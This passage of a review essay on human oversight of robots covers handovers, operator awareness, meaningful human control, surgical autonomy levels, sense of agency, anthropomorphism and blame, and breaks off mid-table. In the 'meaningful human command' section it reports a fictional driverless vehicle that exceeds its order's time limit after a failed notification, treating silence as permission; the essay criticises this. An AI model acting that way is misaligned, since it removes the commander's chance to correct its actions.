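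When a robot hands control to a person, the survey recommends that it communicate six things: its present state, the hazard, the current task, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left. For a robot working over a stove, the message might read: "Right arm extended, pan in path, fetching a cup, no camera view of the handle, stop or withdraw, 1.5 seconds." The operator would need more than 1.5 seconds to read it. The survey also calls for a record of who had control, when that changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient took over. If nobody checks that the recipient took over, the operator and the robot may each wait for the other to act.

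Operators need preparation even for a simple simulated task. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 people guide a simulated robot through a disaster site, switching between steering it themselves and letting it navigate. Each person first had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision. Whenever the control mode changed, the operator heard the alarm used in aircraft when the autopilot disconnects, heard a synthetic voice name the new mode, and saw a notice on the screen. Over five runs, operators reported growing trust in the robot and a better understanding of it, especially when the software, as well as the operator, could change the mode.

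### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator who steers a robot by hand stays informed almost as a side effect. To move a robot arm past a hot pan with a joystick, the operator has to notice the pan, understand that it is hot and predict where the arm will be a second later. Noticing, understanding and predicting are the three parts of what the engineer Mica Endsley called situation awareness. Once software does the steering, the operator no longer has to do any of them. Attention drifts, and while the robot is working well, the operator loses the awareness needed to take over, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

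A reliable robot makes it harder for the operator to stay ready to take over. After watching it make five hundred cups of tea without a problem, an operator might understandably look at a phone during the next one. The operator also gets less practice at steering, and the cases that need a person tend to be the difficult ones, because the software handles the rest. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called effects like these the "ironies of automation".

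Supervising several robots adds to the problem, but businesses have reason to want it because a robot that needs its own full-time supervisor saves little labour. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on connected humanoids, cites evidence that supervising more robots raises an operator's workload and can reduce situation awareness, and that more automation may encourage complacency.

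A rough calculation shows how few robots can take up all of one operator's time. Suppose each robot needs help for two minutes in every twenty, at random times. When one robot asks for help, each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of already needing it. In a fleet of n robots, the chance that at least one other needs help is therefore 1 − 0.9^(n−1), which is 34 per cent for five robots and 61 per cent for ten. The real figures would be higher, because a robot that waits in a queue needs help for longer. With ten robots, the operator would spend all of the time helping and have none left for watching.

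The calculation also assumes that the robots get into trouble independently. Nguyen and colleagues point out that robots on one network can all receive out-of-date information at the same time, so several might need the operator at once.

Software can direct the operator to the robot that most needs attention. Fleet-DAgger, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss, gives priority to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. But it doesn't account for network delay or the time a supervisor needs to switch between robots. An operator who has just switched to a robot's camera feed doesn't know what happened there a minute ago, and has to find out before doing anything useful.

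Other software is designed to detect when an operator has lost track of what is happening. In a simulated task with two robots, Ali and colleagues used eye tracking and the operator's behaviour to classify situation awareness as high or low, with 74 per cent accuracy. That might be enough to trigger a reminder, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether someone is fit to take over a humanoid near a stove. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the effect of fleet size on supervisors' workload remains largely unmeasured.

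A different approach is to match the amount of supervision to the evidence that the robot is safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trustworthiness, and each of the middle ones expects something different from the human:

- T0: nobody has supported a claim that the robot is trustworthy, however good its demonstrations look.
- T1: the robot performs narrow, mostly predefined actions within physical limits, and a person supervises continuously.
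- T2: the robot combines a set of tested skills, but its safety still depends partly on timely human help.
- T3: the robot completes whole tasks under tested conditions, and must recognise when those conditions no longer hold and ask for help before it is too late.
- T4: the robot handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without relying on an immediate human response.
- T5: a managed process keeps the evidence up to date as tasks, software and surroundings change.

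Having one operator supervise ten robots is hard to reconcile with T1 and risky at T2. At T3 it could work if requests for help were rare and came early. A level applies to a robot in a particular task, place and supervision arrangement, so assigning more robots to each operator could lower the level of every robot in the fleet, even if the robots themselves stayed the same. The survey proposes these levels without numerical thresholds, which it leaves to standards for each field.

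### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had a similar worry about people who are nominally in charge. In 2013 the organisation Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not exercise meaningful human control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave that phrase a more exact sense, with two conditions:

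- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises, or ought to recognise, their own moral responsibility for them.

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the conditions come from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action if they act through a mechanism that is their own and that can recognise and respond to reasons for and against the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this account of a single human agent to people and machines that act together.

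Neither condition requires a stop button. A humanoid that slows down near people and never reaches over a hot pan satisfies tracking in that respect, even when its operator is looking away, because its behavior responds to a good human reason: nobody should get scalded. The joystick arm can fail tracking even though the operator steers every movement. If the pan is in the camera's blind spot, the operator's wish to avoid it doesn't affect where the arm goes.

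The tracing condition requires more than a name in a log: someone must both understand the robot well enough and have reason to accept responsibility for it. The operator who holds the stop button may not know how the robot chooses its path, while the engineer who does know may never have considered the kitchen where it is used. If nobody meets both requirements, the condition fails, a possibility philosophers discuss as a responsibility gap.

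Surgical robots show how the demands on a person change as the machine does more. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) work through the first four levels of an autonomy scale from 0 to 5 in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*. At the time, they regarded a robot that performs an entire operation as a distant prospect.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must be able to do | Example |
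|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements, scaling them down and filtering out tremor | Steer, and check that the result matches the intention | The da Vinci system for keyhole surgery |
| 1 | Guides the surgeon's movements or blocks some of them | Override a wrong correction in time | Robots that limit where a surgeon can cut bone |
| 2 | Carries out a task the surgeon has chosen | Watch with hands free, and interrupt | ROBODOC, which mills the thigh bone for a new hip |
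| 3 | Generates a plan for the task | Understand the plan, compare it with others and approve or reject it | CyberKnife, which plans radiation treatment |

At level 0, tracking is close to automatic, because the robot changes the surgeon's movements only to bring them closer to what the surgeon intended. Level 1 robots can resist the surgeon's deliberate movements. A surgeon may mark part of the body as off limits before the operation and then find a good reason to cut there. The robot keeps acting on the earlier reason unless the surgeon can override it. If software learned the boundary from examples, the surgeon also has to check whether the boundary makes sense, which Ficuciello and colleagues expect to require more frequent attention.

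At level 2, the surroundings matter as much as the robot. ROBODOC works on bone, which keeps its shape, so engineers can measure it beforehand and predict what will change. STAR, a research robot, stitched the intestine of an anaesthetised pig, where breathing and blood flow keep moving the tissue. It did better than expert surgeons on several measures. Although both robots were at level 2, STAR's supervisor has more to watch and can predict less of it. A kitchen with people and steam in it is more like the intestine than the bone because it also keeps changing.

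Ficuciello and colleagues also identify a conflict that applies well beyond surgery. One purpose of automating very fine stitching is to let less experienced surgeons offer operations that few can perform by hand. But if only a highly experienced surgeon can tell when the robot is making a mistake, less experienced surgeons cannot properly supervise it. They could not meet the training condition for a stop button or have the understanding that tracing requires. Special training in supervision might solve this, but as of 2019 nobody had shown that it would.

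At Level 3, the operator supervises by judging the robot's plans. A surgeon who approves a plan without understanding why the software selected it has little more control than the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that such robots may need to explain their plans, and warn that people can come to trust a machine's proposal over their own contrary judgement.

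The same paper questions whether a surgeon should always have a veto. When an aneurysm bleeds, a robot might be able to stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could review its plan. The paper suggests a new level between 3 and 4, at which a robot could carry out a few narrow emergency tasks without asking. Tracking might still hold, since the robot would be responding to everyone's reason to save the patient. Tracing would have to lead to the people who decided beforehand which emergencies qualified, because the surgeon in the room would have had no chance to intervene.

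### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose giving up the word "control" for military robots. They describe control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Both become difficult when an enemy jams the radio link or when decisions are needed faster than a person can make them. They also see little point in building an autonomous machine and then requiring a person to watch it constantly.

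Their alternative, meaningful human command, comes from mission command, a military practice in which commanders say what they want and why, set limits, and let subordinates decide how to do it. In their version, the subordinate can be a machine. Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 in a narrower sense, to mean sets of permitted actions modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

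A fictional scenario shows how the proposal would work. A commander needs to send a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one for speed and concealment. The order requires the vehicle to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

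On a one-hour journey, the limit would allow three extra minutes and the detour would take just over four. The detour does no harm, and Hepworth and colleagues present the decision as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show, but it reveals a weakness in the order. The commander asked for a notification and a recommendation but gave no instruction for a lost connection, so the software in effect treated the lack of a reply as permission. A limit that stops applying when the link fails is missing when the commander most needs it. The commander could have prevented this by adding "if you can't reach me, take the detour" or "if you can't reach me, wait".

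The proposal makes operations faster and more resilient to bad links, and lets a commander direct more machines at once. It also fits the chain of command through which armed forces already assign responsibility. But the commander loses much of the chance to correct a particular action before it happens. The commander needs less time and access during the mission but more information and training beforehand, in order to know how the machine will interpret an order. People might easily get this wrong. In an example from Hepworth and colleagues, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data, but soldiers could mistake this for loyalty. A commander who made that mistake might be surprised by what the vehicle did after the sergeant left.

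The contrast with control is also less sharp than the new name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues criticise control in the sense of close supervision, but tracking and tracing never required moment-to-moment supervision. A clear order to a machine that follows the order's purpose would go a long way towards meeting the tracking condition, though tracing would still require a commander who understood the machine. The only demonstration is a story with an invented outcome, which can clarify the idea but offers no evidence that real robots would interpret orders this well.

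### How the robot changes its operator

A robot can also influence the person operating it. Kubota, Ogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Alignment of the attitude of teleoperators with that of a semi-autonomous android*, tested whether people who operate part of a robot come to share the views it expresses. They used ERICA, an android built to look like a young woman, with a synthesised voice and a movable face and hands.

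The 45 participants, mostly university students, first ranked ten Monet paintings by preference. They then watched on a monitor as ERICA spent about six minutes recommending a painting to a man. It was always the painting that the participant had ranked sixth. The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups of 15, and everyone held down a button while ERICA was speaking:

- In the smile group, the button made ERICA smile.
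- In the hand group, it made her hand open and close slightly.
- In the watching group, it only marked the times when she was speaking, and a red dot on the screen confirmed each press.

Software produced ERICA's speech and the rest of her movements, so all three groups saw nearly the same performance. The man seemed to be another participant but was an experimenter, and his half of the picture was a recording. After 15 minutes of unrelated questions about art, the participants ranked the ten paintings again.

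The recommended painting rose by an average of 1.33 places in the smile group and 1.53 in the hand group, but fell by 0.07 in the watching group. Both operating groups differed significantly from the watching group, with large effect sizes of 0.94 and 1.14 standard deviations. The smile and hand groups did not differ significantly from each other, so it made no clear difference whether the operator's movement contributed to the conversation.

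Kubota and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they do, and that the operators may have treated ERICA's recommendation as their own action. The experiment did not test that explanation. The instructions could also have contributed, because the researchers told the operating groups that their movements could help ERICA behave naturally, but told the watching group that the data were for future development. Some of the shift might therefore come from operators feeling that they were on the robot's side, whether or not their button worked.

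The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had 15 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smile group runs from 0.36 to 2.31 places. Kubota and colleagues chose an android because they expected a human appearance to make the robot seem more autonomous, but they did not compare it with a plainer machine, so it is unclear whether the human likeness mattered. Preferring one Monet over another is also very different from judging whether something is safe. Still, if the effect extended to safety judgements, it would weaken supervision, because an operator who had come to agree with the robot's assessment that a path was clear would be less likely to question it.

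### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for a person's feeling of causing an action and its effects. This feeling is easier to measure than control itself, because researchers can ask people about it, and it matters in its own right to people who live or work with robots. However, it does not necessarily show who is in control.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using a household robot in four versions. The robot was the same model each time, and only the source of its actions changed. Participants rated their sense of agency on six questions with a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers, which gives these scores:

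| Version of the robot | Acts by itself? | Who programs or steers it | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | No | The user | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | Yes | The user | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | The maker | 1.5 |
| Steered by a professional | No | An outside operator | 1.4 |

Autonomy lowered the score by about 0.9 points when users had taught the robot themselves. An outside operator's involvement lowered it by 2.0 points, and it then made almost no difference whether the robot acted by itself. Users who trusted the outside operator scored 1.25 points higher, which brings their score for the professionally steered robot to 2.6, about the same as for the robot they had taught themselves.

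Participants' preferences depended on how risky the task was. For watering plants and fetching the post, they mostly favoured the robots that act by themselves. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they could steer first and the fully autonomous one last. The participants were a small group aged 18 to 34, mostly women, who judged the robots from descriptions without using them. People's preferences might be different after a month with a robot in the house.

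In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), Mol, Prendergast and colleagues had 26 participants use a tool on the end of a real robot arm to grind away simulated damage on a screen. The researchers assigned each of the job's two parts, moving the tool to the right place and pressing down, to either the person or the robot. When the robot did both, the person supervised and could press a button to interrupt it. To keep supervisors alert, the researchers programmed the robot to stray outside the damaged area at certain points. The figures below are medians. Participants rated their autonomy from 1 to 21 and their frustration from 0 to 100, and the last column counts grinding where there was no damage to remove.

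| Position | Force | Felt autonomy | Frustration | Time | Unwanted grinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 20.5 | 24 | 110 s | 0 |
| Person | Robot | 18.5 | 29 | 113 s | 21 |
| Robot | Person | 6.5 | 66 | 109 s | 12,368 |
| Robot | Robot | 4.5 | 10 | 91 s | 5,269 |

People's felt autonomy fell by 2 points when they gave up control of force and by 14 when they gave up control of position. Mol and colleagues suggest that people feel in charge of a task when they decide where the tool goes. Supervisors felt the least autonomous and reported a median engagement of 12 out of 21, compared with 18.5 for manual work. However, they found supervising more satisfying than pressing down while the robot moved the tool. The sample was mostly male, each condition lasted only five trials, and the autonomy question came from a new questionnaire that has not been fully validated.

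People can feel in control while controlling very little. Participants who operated part of the android ERICA rated, from 1 to 9, whether they felt she was working because they were operating her. Those who operated her smile gave an average of 8.1, and those who operated her hand gave 7.5. They did control those movements, but they had no influence over what ERICA said. They also couldn't affect whether the man bought a postcard of the painting, because he was on a recording. If a humanoid salesperson misled a customer, an operator with a strong sense of agency might sincerely accept blame for words that the software chose.

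An operator may also lack the skill to steer the robot. Yang and colleagues' participants wanted to steer it themselves when the stakes were high, though some doubted that they could do it well. Chen and colleagues' results support this doubt, since novices who steered their building robot by hand failed at the two harder tasks almost every time. A parent who insists on steering the snack-making arm may feel responsible and reassured but still knock the nuts into the bowl.

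People can also have some control without feeling that they do. In Mol and colleagues' experiment, the participants who supplied the force felt little autonomy, although they could stop the grinding at any moment by reducing the force below 5 newtons. This was hard to do well while the tool followed someone else's path, and they did significantly more unwanted grinding than the participants who controlled position. The supervisors felt even less autonomous, yet they could use their button to limit the robot's errors.

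A low sense of agency can also mean that another person has control. The professionally steered robot in Yang and colleagues' survey scored lowest of the four, but a human was directing every movement. The householder's low sense of agency was accurate in one practical respect, because the survey described a robot that could be turned off only with a switch on its body, so anyone away from home could not cut its power.

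An operator's own account is therefore poor evidence of how much control they had. In Chiou and colleagues' 2021 experiment, operators reported understanding the robot better with practice. They probably did, since their performance also improved, but the questionnaire measured only whether they thought they had read the robot's intentions correctly. Planted errors like those in the grinding task test control more directly. A maker could have a humanoid make harmless errors at moments the operator can't predict, with the usual number of robots on the screen and the usual network delay, and count how often the operator steps in before the arm would have reached the pan.

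## How humanlike appearance and behaviour change who seems to be acting

Bystanders seldom see who controls a robot. The person scalded in the kitchen saw the robot's forearm catch a pan handle, but the operator, if there was one, may have been in another city. Bystanders have to judge who did it from how the robot looks, how it behaves and what other people have said about it.

### From a designed feature to a belief about control

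Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, treat humanlike design and anthropomorphism as separate things that affect each other. A humanlike feature prompts people to attribute a human quality to the robot. That attribution affects how they interpret the robot's next movement, which then strengthens or weakens the attribution. In their example, a robot with eyes moves away when someone approaches. One person may conclude that it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. An engineer who knows the eyes are only for show may conclude neither.

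Forming a belief about who controls the robot requires a further inference. Suppose the humanoid in the kitchen turns its face to the cup before reaching for it. A bystander who takes this as looking may think that the robot saw the cup and decided to fetch it. Another bystander, who has heard of teleoperation, may think that somebody in a headset is looking at the cup. Only the first bystander, who attributes a mind to the robot, is anthropomorphising, because a human operator does have human qualities.

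Phillips and de Visser do not divide features into semiotic and behavioural, but most of those they discuss fit one kind or the other:

| Feature | Kind | What people tend to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Semiotic | Feelings, social understanding, a sense of right and wrong |
| Arms, legs and hands | Semiotic | An ability to act on the physical world |
| Skin, hair and clothing | Semiotic | A general resemblance to a person |
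| Moving gaze | Behavioural | Attention and intention |
| Giving way to people | Behavioural | Manners, or fear |

A robot's voice counts partly as appearance, because its sound suggests a human, and partly as behaviour, because that includes its timing and choice of words. The definition Phillips and de Visser use also covers humanlike processes inside the machine, such as learning from rewards. These fit neither category because a bystander can't see them.

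People infer different things from different features, so a designer can choose which ones to include. A hospital robot might have arms but only a minimal face, so that patients are less likely to treat it as a moral decision-maker.

People do not always respond as the designer intended. They may see nothing human in a humanlike robot, or they may attribute human qualities to a machine with no humanlike features, which Phillips and de Visser call emergent anthropomorphism. Even when the design works, the observer can be wrong about who is in control. The bystander might find the steered humanoid alert and considerate, as its designer wanted, without knowing who moved its arm.

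### When people know that someone is steering

Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, did not find that people saw more humanity in a robot when it had a human shape or was said to act on its own, though they had expected both effects. They showed 99 students a video, about three and a half minutes long, in which a robot demonstrated its abilities and then chatted with a student about college football. Half the participants saw the humanoid NAO, which is about 58 centimetres tall, and the other half saw PeopleBot, a wheeled machine about one and a half metres tall with cameras and grippers. The script and voice were the same, and the movements were closely matched. Before the video, an experimenter told each participant either that the robot had artificial intelligence and acted by itself, or that a person in another room was controlling it.

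Afterwards the students marked each adjective on a checklist as true or false of the robot. Those who believed that a person was in control marked more of the social adjectives as true, both flattering ones, such as "friendly" and "caring", and unflattering ones, such as "rude" and "impatient". The students also ranked 14 other adjectives by how well they fitted the robot. Seven described humanlike traits, such as "thoughtful" and "jealous", and seven described physical or behavioural traits, such as "agile" and "energetic". The humanlike traits ranked higher for PeopleBot than for NAO.

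Crowell and colleagues explain the remote-control result by what they call indirect agency. The students may have treated the robot as a kind of interface and aimed their adjectives at the person operating it. Other experiments they cite are consistent with this. Children showed more empathy towards teleoperated robots, and people found a teleoperated rescue robot warmer and more attentive than an autonomous one. But nobody asked the students whom they had in mind. The story about artificial intelligence may also have made the other group think of the robot as more of a machine.

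Crowell and colleagues suggest that the appearance result arose because NAO's small size made it look like a toy. They had tried to prevent this by standing it on a table so that both robots' heads were at the same height in the picture.

The ranking method could also explain this result, because moving one group of the 14 adjectives up the list moves the other down. If people found NAO nimble, they would have ranked "agile" and "energetic" higher and "thoughtful" lower, even if they found it just as thoughtful as PeopleBot. On the checklist, where every adjective could apply, the robot's shape made no significant difference to the human adjectives. On a separate scale, the students rated NAO as more expressive than PeopleBot.

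Both effects were modest. What participants were told about who controlled the robot explained about 6 per cent of the variation in social adjectives not explained by other factors, and it had no significant effect on the ranking. The participants were students aged 18 to 22 at one university, and none of them met a robot. Earlier research had found that people respond similarly to filmed and live robots, but people watching a filmed chat about football face no danger. The experiment also used only one robot of each shape, so it cannot separate the effect of human form from that of size, wheels or other differences. The results give some reason to doubt that a human shape alone makes a robot seem more like a person, and stronger reason to think that people describe a robot differently depending on who they believe is controlling it.

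### Telling a human from an AI in the same body

The students in that experiment were told who was in control. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can work it out for themselves. They used a Unitree G1, a child-sized humanoid with a screen for a face. In some clips, a human operator supplied the speech, facial expressions and arm movements through a microphone, a camera and a virtual-reality headset. In the others, software generated all three. A cloned voice and a shared animated face made the two versions look and sound like the same individual.

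Fifty people watched eight clips online, each 5 to 40 seconds long, and rated each from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). On average, the human-operated clips scored only 0.34 points higher. Li and colleagues had decided to count a difference of less than 2 points as practically none, and the 90 per cent confidence interval, from −0.98 to 1.67, fell within that limit.

Viewers may have had some skill that the average doesn't show. If half of them rated the human clips 5 points higher and the other half rated them 5 points lower, the average difference would be zero, even though everyone had noticed something. Li and colleagues did not report the percentage of correct answers or how confident people were.

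Both figures come from an earlier live experiment reported in *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025). In it, 34 people in Barcelona talked to a two-armed mobile robot called IVO. They asked it for information about a university building and decided whether to hand it a package. A person typed the robot's replies for half of the participants, and a language model wrote them for the other half. Each participant had four conversations, with average lengths ranging from about 1.5 to 4.5 minutes, and said after each one whether a human or an AI was operating the robot.

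They were right in 71 of 136 cases, or 52 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The errors were lopsided, however:

| Actual operator | Participants answered "AI" | Participants answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| AI (68 conversations) | 53 | 15 |
| Human (68 conversations) | 50 | 18 |

Participants answered "AI" about three quarters of the time, whether an AI or a human was operating the robot. More confident participants were more often right when the operator was an AI and more often wrong when it was a human. Both patterns would appear if confident people tended to say "AI".

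Some of this comes from the experiment's design. The human operators typed their replies, and the robot read them out in the same synthetic voice it used for the AI. The language model waited about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate human typing, or 19 seconds for 60 characters. Many participants complained about the slow replies and took them as a sign of AI. The robot's movements came from the same software in both conditions, so the participants were judging the words. Only two people served as operators, and their style may have affected the result.

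Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025), in *React to This (RTT)*, propose a nonverbal test in which a person interacts with a humanlike agent for one minute. The agent passes if most people believe a human was operating it, a standard that the human operators in Barcelona would not have met.

Viewers in the G1 study judged whether a person or software was controlling the robot by how natural it seemed, its timing, and whether its speech, face and gestures matched. They took stiff timing, repeated movements and mismatches as signs of software. These cues are all behavioural, and the robot's body couldn't help viewers decide because it was the same in every clip.

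A viewer of a 40-second clip cannot interrupt the robot, ask it about yesterday or see what it does when a child runs into the room. People who share a kitchen with it for a month could do all three, and might become much better at telling who is in control, or worse if control passes smoothly between the operator and the software. But accidents often happen during short encounters with a stranger's robot. Someone who sees a humanoid for half a minute before it spills boiling water has about as much evidence as a viewer of the clip, and will probably start by guessing who is to blame.

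### Bomb-disposal robots as teammates

Crews gave names and ranks to the bomb-disposal robots that US forces took to Iraq and Afghanistan, even though the robots looked nothing like people. They were tracked machines with an arm and cameras, and a soldier steered them by radio with something like a video-game controller. They could do a few things alone, such as turning themselves upright or retracing their route after losing the signal. Sandry's *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots* collects examples from news reports and interviews of how soldiers treated them. One soldier said of a robot called Frankenstein, "He did feel like family." Others who brought in damaged robots refused a new one and wanted the same machine repaired, while the repair technicians were more willing to replace it.

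For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel. Nearly all insisted that the robot was a tool, but many also described it as an extension of themselves, and some as a mascot or something humanlike. One sergeant called it "an extension of my hands". Another said, partly as a joke, that people could recognise an operator's attitudes from the way a robot worked. The soldiers did not expect from a robot what they expected from a human colleague, and Carpenter found little sign that they felt the same affection for it. Asked about emotions, one soldier mentioned anger and frustration, because the robots lost radio contact and sometimes spun in circles for no reason he could find. PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* quotes Carpenter's description of the robots as tools that "act as a stand-in for a team member", which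 is probably more accurate than "teammate".

These soldiers knew who was in control, and could give a robot a personality without believing that it made its own decisions. Anthropomorphism therefore does not have to involve a mistaken belief about control. The soldier who recognised a colleague in the robot's movements was paying attention to the operator rather than the machine, as Crowell and colleagues suspect their students did.

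The robots seemed most like independent beings when the operator's control failed. A robot called Sgt. Talon had survived several explosions, then broke down one day, and a bomb destroyed its replacement. One of the crew suggested that Sgt. Talon had shut down because he knew something bad was coming. When a fault has no obvious cause, people can explain it by what the robot wanted, and Phillips and de Visser cite research in which people were more inclined to anthropomorphise machines that were unpredictable.

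Researchers disagree about why soldiers become attached to the robots. Ian Roderick, whose work Sandry discusses, attributes the attachment to the robots' value as life-savers and not to any false impression of autonomy. Sandry accepts that this matters, but argues that soldiers also respond to small movements of the camera and arm as if they were glances and gestures. In a later book, Carpenter reports the soldiers' own explanations, which include team dynamics, time spent with a particular robot, loneliness, boredom and humour, none of which requires the robot to have a face.

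### How much human form adds

The evidence suggests that once people know a robot, human form matters less than behaviour and shared work, although no experiment here varied all three. Bomb-disposal crews became attached to machines without any human form. Behaviour alone can also make a robot seem alive. Sandry describes AUR, a robotic desk lamp that turned and changed colour in response to a person's voice and movements. Even when the lamp only followed orders, one participant sometimes felt it was more alive than a machine.

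A robot's form probably matters more to strangers than to people who know the robot. Phillips and de Visser review research that generally finds that people attribute more human qualities to robots that look more human. The experiment with NAO and PeopleBot is an exception, which the robots' sizes could plausibly explain. Someone who has just walked into the kitchen doesn't know how the robot usually behaves and can judge it only by its body. The incident monitor did the same when it inferred from a humanoid's shape that it was autonomous. A crew member with months of experience would learn little new from the robot's shape.

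### Whether to design anthropomorphism out

One response is to treat anthropomorphism as a user's mistake. People who take this view hold that a robot is a tool whose humanlike features mislead people about what it is, and that designers should remove those features or keep reminding users that the robot is a machine. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that talking about robots as if they were people is misleading. Others worry that a robot companion offers a lonely person only the illusion of a relationship.

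Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Humanoids* that a humanoid's gaze, tone and gestures win people's trust before the robot has shown that it is reliable. People who overestimate the robot may stand too close, give it tasks it can't do, or wait too long to intervene when it malfunctions. As a remedy, they propose making the robot's limits, uncertainties and "control boundaries" explicit.

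Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, argues that robots are instruments, but that people make them, name them and fit them into existing social roles, all of which shapes what the robots mean to them. He rejects both the "naïve instrumentalism" that sees robots as mere tools and the "uncritical posthumanism" that welcomes them as beings in their own right. Giving a household robot a woman's name, for example, reinforces the idea that housework is for women. Designers cannot fully control such meanings, since someone may always take a friendly gesture as a hostile one. Coeckelbergh therefore thinks we should examine anthropomorphism critically and ask who profits from it. A company that presents its robot as a friend may be drawing attention away from the people who use it to collect data or sell things.

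Coeckelbergh's account fits the bomb-disposal crews better than the error view does. A soldier who holds a robot's controller and says the robot felt like family has made no mistake that a plainer design could correct, and the design was already about as plain as possible. But the error view fits a customer who believes a humanoid is choosing its own words when an operator is speaking through it. That belief is false however people talk about robots, and checking the log of commands would confirm this. Coeckelbergh's concern about hidden interests is a good reason to find out who moved a robot's arm, but his analysis of meaning does not answer that question.

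Designers can correct a false belief about who controls a robot without removing its face. A humanoid could show on its chest whether a person or software was directing it, as an accurate label on a maker's demonstration video would. People would probably still describe the robot in human terms, since the students who watched NAO or PeopleBot did so more when they believed a person was in control.

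## How people divide blame between operator and robot

In most experiments on blame, researchers tell people whether a person or software controlled the robot, describe or stage a failure, and ask who was at fault. The answers show whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame.

Researchers ask a wider range of questions than their papers' titles suggest. Some ask what caused the failure, who is to blame, or who should get the credit when things go well. Others ask people how responsible they feel for a task, and a conscientious worker might give a high rating even when nothing goes wrong. Later papers sometimes confuse these measures, so the details of each experiment matter.

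### Experiments that vary autonomy

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan gave 164 people accounts of workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. In some accounts the human operated the robot, and in others the robot was autonomous and the human only monitored it. Participants divided the blame among the human, the robot and environmental factors. According to their paper's abstract, which Inverse reprinted, a non-autonomous robot got almost as little blame as the environment, while an autonomous one got almost as much as the human.

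In the abstract, humans still came first in the overall order of blame, but news coverage made the result for autonomous robots sound stronger. NC State University, where Gillan is a professor, announced that people "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous. Readers of the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) might conclude that the human escapes blame.

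As the robot's job changed, the human went from operating the robot to monitoring it. People may have seen the autonomous robot as capable of being at fault, or they may have thought that a monitor had done less than an operator. Either way, Gillan sees a problem for employers, who could find it harder to hold employees accountable if people blame the robot.

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, had already found that people held a robot more responsible when it acted by itself, though later authors describe the finding differently:

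- Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, write that the autonomous robot got more of both blame and credit, even when its autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.
- Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, describe the measure as responsibility for the accuracy of the work, which they distinguish from moral responsibility.
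- Matsui and Koike (2021), in *Who Is to Blame?*, mention only responsibility for failure.

The effect runs in the same direction in all three. But a robot can be responsible for accuracy, as a kitchen scale is, without anyone thinking it deserves criticism.

The pattern is less regular when people have more parties to choose from. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey that asked who was responsible when robotic surgery harmed a patient. When the surgeon made the main decisions, 48.9 per cent chose the surgeon. When the robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63.4 per cent chose the manufacturer. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, opinion split among the surgeon (39.5 per cent), the manufacturer (25.1) and the hospital (21.3). The surgeon was the most common choice at both the lowest and the highest level of autonomy.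 The middle scenario specified a technical malfunction, which gives people an obvious reason to blame the manufacturer at any level of autonomy.

### Experiments that vary human-likeness

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), 292 students spent about 20 minutes collecting parts with a partner called Chip. Chip was a man, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. The robots were the same machine with different coverings. One had a face, hair, arms, legs, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, and the other was a silver box. The instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate. Chip knew where the parts were and the student fetched them, with a few planned problems, such as a direction to the wrong drawer. Every pair then received the same scores, from 72 to 100 per cent.

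Students rated several aspects of the work from 1 to 7. These are the averages for the two robots:

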